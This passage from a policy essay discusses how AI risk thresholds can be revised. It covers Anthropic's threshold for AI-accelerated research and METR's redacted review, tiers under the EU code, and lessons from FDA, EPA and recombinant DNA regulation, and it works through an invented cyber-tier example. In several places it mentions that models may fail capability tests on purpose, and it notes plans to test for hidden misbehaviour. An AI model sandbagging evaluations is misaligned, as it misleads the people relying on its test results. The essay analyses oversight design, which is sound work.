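Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could list the kinds of evidence but not say what it showed. According to Bot Mutiny, the list included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

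Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because spreading methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to control. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

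In an earlier case, in August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording was defensible, but it made the result look clearer than it was.

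Anthropic can use everything it knows to revise its thresholds, including confidential information, whereas the FDA is not allowed to rely on trade secrets to reclassify a device. The public therefore has to trust Anthropic's judgement and METR's. METR has acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### A threshold met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report the day after it came out and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic amended its filing on November 10 to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. A day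 before the amendment, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Acting on a forecast helps if progress is about to accelerate, because a company that waited for a clear measurement would be preparing its safeguards after the models had arrived. FDA had good evidence about mesh only after thousands of women had received it, and few people would want to wait for that kind of evidence about self-improving AI.

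A forecast is harder to check, however, and the duties that follow from it are less certain. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic only expects to cross the threshold, and Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, there may be no such model yet, and so no requirement to have the next report reviewed. One of the commitments to delay does cover models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close, which would be hard to show while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are building comparable models.

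The policy's other plans for this threshold are more concrete. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models systematically for hidden misbehaviour, and pursue unusually ambitious security research. It had already started some of this work, so crossing the threshold changed the tier more clearly than it changed what the company immediately had to do.

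### Tiers and forecasts under the EU code of practice

The European Union has tried to get companies to forecast when their models will cross capability thresholds. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, lets developers show that they meet the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

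Signatories must set "systemic risk tiers" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. They must define each tier by a model's capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as its tendency to misbehave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the company's model has reached. The company must also explain which safeguards each tier requires and leave a safety margin.

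The companies still set their own thresholds, but they can no longer freely choose which risks to assess. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its own framework but must still assess harmful manipulation under the code.

For each tier, a signatory must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions. Suppose a new safeguard takes nine months to build and the company sees a 30% chance of reaching the next tier within that time. If it waits for a test result before starting work, it accepts a 30% chance of having the model before the safeguard. Having to make a forecast forces the company to notice this risk while it can still act.

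The code also requires a signatory to reassess its framework at least once a year, record how and why the framework changes, and send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a new version. The public may see only a summary. The AI Office is therefore better placed than most outsiders to tell whether a company has changed a threshold just before reaching it.

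Forecasts of when AI will reach a tier can be compared over time only if the tier's definition stays the same. A company that had predicted in March 2026 when AI would "compress two years of progress into one" would have been predicting a different event from the one Anthropic defined that July. To judge the prediction, the AI Office would first have to work out how much the new wording had changed the date on which AI would reach the tier.

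## Designing AI thresholds that can be revised

Regulators often promise to revisit their rules and seldom do. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US government programmes that update old rules as knowledge improves, which they call "planned adaptation". To qualify, a government must commit in advance to re-evaluating a rule and work to produce new facts for that re-evaluation. Only five of 32 candidates qualified. Six of the others had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. The highway safety agency did study the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used those studies to adjust a rule.

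The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on six common air pollutants. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each limit every five years, and it also funded a ten-year research programme to inform upcoming reviews. EPA has often been late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it has tightened some limits and relaxed others. For airborne particles, it also changed what it measures. It first counted all particles, then only those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller ones to more harm. A compute threshold may also need a change in what it measures, since a new number won't help much if training compute no longer tracks danger.

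The AI Act meets half of this definition by requiring the Commission to carry out a yearly review. But the first review had little new evidence to examine because the duties for high-risk AI systems had not yet taken effect.

### When to start strict

A regulator's choice between a strict and a lenient starting tier depends largely on how it can learn and whether it can undo a mistake. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that learns the effects of an activity only by allowing it.

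Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A product has a 60% chance of benefiting society by $10 million a year and a 40% chance of costing it $20 million a year, so its expected value in the first year is −$2 million. After that year everyone learns which kind it is, and it has five more years of use ahead. The regulator keeps a good product and withdraws a bad one at a cost of *k*. In millions of dollars, allowing the product is worth

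−2 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4*k* = 28 − 0.4*k*.

This is positive if *k*, the cost of withdrawal, is below $70 million. In that case, the regulator should allow the product even though it expects the product to do harm in the first year. If withdrawal costs more than that, the regulator should block the product at the start.

For AI, *k* depends on how a company releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it for every user within hours. Once a company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. Companies can also raise *k* on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that Facebook began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which made a later break-up more costly. An AI company could do the same by building its model into customers' systems before a review.

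*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds testing before release. The regulator tracks the probability that a product is good. It abandons the product if that probability falls to *s*, approves it if the probability rises to *S*, and withdraws an approved product if the probability later falls to *z*. Under the best policy, *z* lies between *s* and *S*, so a product generally needs better evidence to enter the market than to stay there. A tier system can likewise use different thresholds for moving up and moving down.

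Henry and colleagues also argue that the threat of liability helps when a good product would bring few benefits to anyone but its maker, because it discourages the maker from testing too many poor prospects. When the wider benefits are large, they favour removing liability and approving more leniently, because firms would otherwise test too little. An AI model that finds security flaws for defenders could have large wider benefits. But their main model assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the product is withdrawn, which poorly describes a single catastrophic attack.

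A regulator can limit a product's release instead of approving or banning it outright. In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and a tax on expected harm fails because the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The regulator does better to choose between full release and a trial with a limited group, then use the trial's results to permit wider release or withdraw the product. A trial with *μ* users produces information with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users needed for certainty and *α* is less than 1. If *α* is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of *κ* users has a 50% chance of producing information. Expected harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial yields more information relative to the harm it risks than a large one. Guerreiro and colleagues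 cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. For cyberattacks, though, one malicious user could do enormous damage, so the choice of participants matters more than their number.

They also summarise two earlier models that reach different conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the risk of disaster over time, which favours delay. Gans assumes that people learn by using the technology, which can favour faster adoption if they can reverse it. Together, these models favour starting with strict rules when a regulator can learn about the risk without wide use and would find a mistake hard to undo. Dangerous capabilities fit these conditions fairly well, because evaluators can test for them before release. Biased hiring software fits them less well, because some of its faults appear only in use and the provider can usually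 correct them.

### How biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA

Biologists started with strict rules in the 1970s, when recombinant DNA techniques let them put genes from one species into another, most often into the bacterium *E. coli*. Nobody had been harmed, but some scientists feared that they might create a microbe that resisted antibiotics, produced toxins or caused cancer. In 1974 a group of them called for a pause on certain experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, issued guidelines.

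Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relied on microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, such as bacteria that needed nutrients rarely found in nature. NIH assigned each permitted kind of experiment a level on each scale and prohibited some other kinds.

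Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The biologists who wrote them had consulted too few infection experts, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain, K-12, was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for revision, and the guidelines stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

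Scientists investigated whether the fears were justified without waiting for an accident. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH scientists also planned to test the risk directly by exposing animals to bacteria carrying foreign DNA. Opponents sued to stop the study, but a court ruled for the government in March 1978.

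The December 1978 revision of the NIH guidelines lowered containment for most experiments and created a process for further changes. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting of its advisory committee, the committee debated it in public and voted, and an official then decided. According to Talbot, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months from then on. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main steps.

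| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | NIH issues the guidelines |
| December 1978 | Lower containment, some exemptions and a revision procedure |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Further revision, with the rules still mandatory for institutions that NIH funds |

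Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had by then carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer, who both helped raise the original alarm, recommend the same approach for other uncertain hazards.

The first relaxation, in 1978, relied heavily on expert agreement because NIH set up its formal risk-assessment programme only in 1979. Grist also repeats a charge by the critic Susan Wright that the scientists planning the risk experiments avoided known pathogens partly for political reasons, and that some test animals developed tumours anyway. This account is second-hand, but scientists who wanted to get on with their research did help to design the tests, which created a risk of bias. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking critics to help choose the worst case to test. It should also relax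 the rules only for the uses that the tests covered. The National Academies noted that the risk of deliberately releasing new organisms into the environment remained an open question.

### Where AI differs from devices and bacteria

Evidence about the E. coli strain K-12 stayed useful because biologists kept using the same strain, but AI models change within months. The FDA took 30 months to reclassify surgical staplers after proposing to do so, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. A regulator therefore needs a test it can repeat on each new model, and it should treat old results as expired when the model or its tools change substantially.

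FDA could split blood pumps into two classes by intended use, but the same AI model can help a hospital find a security flaw or help a criminal exploit it. A regulator can instead vary who gets access, for example by letting vetted security teams use the full model and everyone else a filtered version. This no longer works once a company publishes the weights, because users can remove the filters and share copies.

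Evaluations may understate what a model can do, because testers may miss the best prompts and tools or the model may do badly on purpose. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. Regulators also cannot rely on incident records for the gravest harms, because there are none until the first catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule, even millions of harmless uses may not rule out an unacceptable risk.

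AI is easier to regulate than medical devices in two respects. A company that hosts its model can count how often people use it, whereas FDA's injury database doesn't show how often devices are used. The company can also change the safeguards for all its users at once, without having to find a product in thousands of hospitals, as a device maker might.

### The parts of a revision procedure

Revisable thresholds need something to trigger a review. FDA has no schedule for re-examining device types, which probably helps explain why it has moved so few into a higher risk class. A schedule would work for AI if the intervals were short, and EPA's late reviews suggest that outsiders should be able to enforce it in court. Some researchers would use injury or recall counts as triggers for devices, but such counts suit only the more frequent and visible AI harms. For weapons or cyberattacks, regulators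 need earlier signals, such as a test score, a near miss or a new tool that makes existing models more capable.

The regulator should also decide in advance what evidence to collect and which results would change the tier. The studies FDA ordered on mesh provided good comparisons with ordinary surgery, but FDA ordered none for the 16 backlog device types it moved down or split. Ordering studies should be easier for AI, since evaluators can repeat many tests in days or weeks.

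Deciding who should do the testing is harder. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. They would give the main responsibility to whichever of the firm or regulator can investigate at lower cost. AI developers usually have better access to the model and more computing power, but they may have little reason to look for harms. If a regulator allows products whose harms are unknown and fines firms for known harms, a firm that investigates only exposes itself to fines. If the regulator bans products with unknown harms but takes all the profit once a harm is known, investigating still earns the firm nothing. Firms therefore need some reward for producing good evidence, such as a lower tier. Early testing also lets software developers fix what they find,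 a benefit that Figueroa and colleagues leave out because they assume that firms can't easily modify the product.

The burden of proof should depend on whether a model is moving to a higher or lower tier, as it did for devices when FDA moved mesh to class III and left its makers to prove it safe. This suits AI because low test scores are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A regulator should be able to move a model up when it can't rule out that ability, and a developer that wants a lower tier should have to rule it out. But the regulator must say what evidence would be enough, which Anthropic did not do when it called its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 provisional. The developer's evidence should be open to its competitors where that is safe, since secret data helped keep contact lenses in class III for years.

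All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused officials of resisting the board's recommendations. FDA's advisory panels were a weaker check on the backlog decisions because they worked from much the same evidence as the agency. AI companies currently both assess the evidence and change their own thresholds.

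An outside body could take over the assessment if it had the kind of access METR had at Anthropic and could publish more of what it found. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a leading role for one of the main machine-learning conferences. Such a conference could help settle which tests are sound, but many of its researchers work for the companies concerned, so it should not be the only judge.

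Deadlines need a default for when the regulator misses them. Without one, FDA took until 2019 to finish classifying its pre-1976 devices, whereas a fixed date and a default ended the deadlock over contact lenses. Deadlines for revising AI tiers should be weeks or months, and the default should depend on the direction of the change. If test results justify a higher tier and the regulator does nothing, the model should move up. If a developer asks for a lower tier, the model should stay where it is, but the regulator should have to explain any delay publicly. Otherwise the regulator could keep a safe model in the strict tier by not answering.

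The transition period for products already in use should depend on whether people have a good alternative. US law gave makers of mesh far longer than makers of defibrillators, regardless of the alternatives available. With hosted AI models, a hospital that relies on one to defend its network may need time to replace it, while a casual user can probably accept a new filter the same day. No transition period can remove copies of published weights already in circulation. The AI Act's exemption for designs sold before the high-risk duties begin is a poor example to follow, because it has no end date for most private products that stay unchanged.

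The last part is a way to reverse a decision. In the Menaflex case, FDA could not simply withdraw a clearance that it thought was a mistake. A regulator can avoid this problem by making a lower tier conditional from the start. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a similar plan for drugs, in which regulators would approve a drug early for a limited group of patients, follow those patients through registries and health records, and then adapt the licence. A conditional tier works for a hosted model, but a regulator that lets a company publish a model's weights has no comparable way to reverse that decision.

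### A cyber threshold through two rounds of evidence

Suppose that a strict tier covers models that can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. All the numbers in this example are invented. Every six months, an independent institute gives the model 400 different target systems with up-to-date defences and records the share *r* that it breaks into. The institute then calculates

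*U* = 1.5 × (*r* + 1.645 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)),

where *n* is the number of targets. The part in brackets is an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate. The factor of 1.5 allows for attackers who have better tools than the testers.

The regulator sets the threshold for moving a model up by comparing *pH* with *C*. It estimates that each percentage point of success adds $10 million a year in harm that strict safeguards would prevent. The safeguards cost $100 million a year, so they break even at 10%. A model moves up if *U* reaches 10% and moves down only if *U* falls below 5%. The gap prevents small changes in the score from moving the model back and forth.

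| Test | Targets | Break-ins | *r* | *U* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 11.9% | Moves up |
| July, first result | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 5.7% | Stays in the strict tier |
| July, with extra tests | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% | 4.6% | Moves down |

In January the model breaks into only 6% of the targets, but *U* is above 10%. The regulator has 14 days to find an error in the test. If it does nothing, the model moves to a higher tier. Vetted security teams keep their access, while other users get a version that refuses to attack systems.

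By July, software makers have fixed many of the flaws that the model used to exploit. The model is as capable as before, but it breaks into fewer of the new targets. Its success rate is 2.5%, half the downward line, but *U* is slightly too high because 400 targets leave too much uncertainty. The developer pays for tests on 1,600 more. It must choose the number of extra targets beforehand, so that it cannot stop after a lucky run. The institute counts every result, including the first 400. The success rate stays the same, but *U* falls to 4.6% and the regulator moves the model down. More exact methods give slightly higher values of *U* but lead to the same three decisions.

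The lower tier applies only to the hosted model. The developer still may not publish the weights, because they could not be recalled if the next round produced a bad result. If *U* reaches 10% again, the strict safeguards return within a day. A new model stays in the strict tier until the institute has tested it, even if its predecessor had moved down. This rule avoids the weakness of 510(k) clearance, in which each device could inherit its class from an earlier one.

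The factor of 1.5 would not protect against a model that failed tests on purpose, so the institute would need separate tests for that, and a suspicious result should block a move to a lower tier. The least certain number is the $10 million for each percentage point. If the true figure were $50 million, strict safeguards would break even at 2% and the model should have stayed in the strict tier in July. The regulator would therefore have to review the thresholds as well as the model, and publish its reasons for any change before it saw the next scores.

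### How much evidence to demand

The example assumes that a regulator may act before anyone has suffered harm, which is disputed. Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" have often meant that governments should regulate only on strong evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that similar calls helped delay regulation and protect industry in debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they set out 15 goals for doing so.

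There are also good reasons to require evidence of harm before banning a product. Figueroa and colleagues warn that precautionary bans can block valuable products, citing the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners, though they also cite bans that prevented severe harm, including the US ban on thalidomide. In their model, a regulator that cares about consumers but ignores profits tends to be too cautious, so they would allow bans without proof of harm only when the expected harm is very large. Guerreiro and colleagues quote a different argument from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that AI's risks are real but that the only appropriate way to address them is "to ship product and learn".

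Altman's approach makes sense for faults that appear often and that a company can correct. It is a bad way to learn whether a model can help cause a catastrophe, since the most informative result would be the catastrophe itself. Waiting for evidence can also fail when the stakes are lower, because the duties may be needed to produce the missing evidence, as in the Commission's first review of the AI Act's lists. A sensible compromise is to require little proof for duties that produce information, such as testing and incident reports, and much more for bans or costly safeguards. Even for those, the proof should concern how large and plausible the harm is, since proof that it has already happened may come too late.

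Another objection is that frequent revision undermines legal certainty. McCray and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator may struggle to enforce a rule it might soon soften, and that companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps disrupting their plans. Groups that represent the public may also fear that companies will outspend them each time the regulator reopens a question. Ottaviani and Wickelgren add that the threat of a later reversal can deter firms from starting projects that would have been profitable and good for society. In some cases, they would have the regulator commit in advance to a lenient standard for later review, or to no later review.

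These costs are a good reason to limit how often a tier can change and to make each change predictable. They are a weaker reason to keep thresholds fixed, because a rule without a revision procedure can still change suddenly. Companies preparing for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, were not certain until that July that the start would be delayed by 16 months. They would have known better what to expect with a fixed test, published thresholds and a known review date, even if the tier changed more often.
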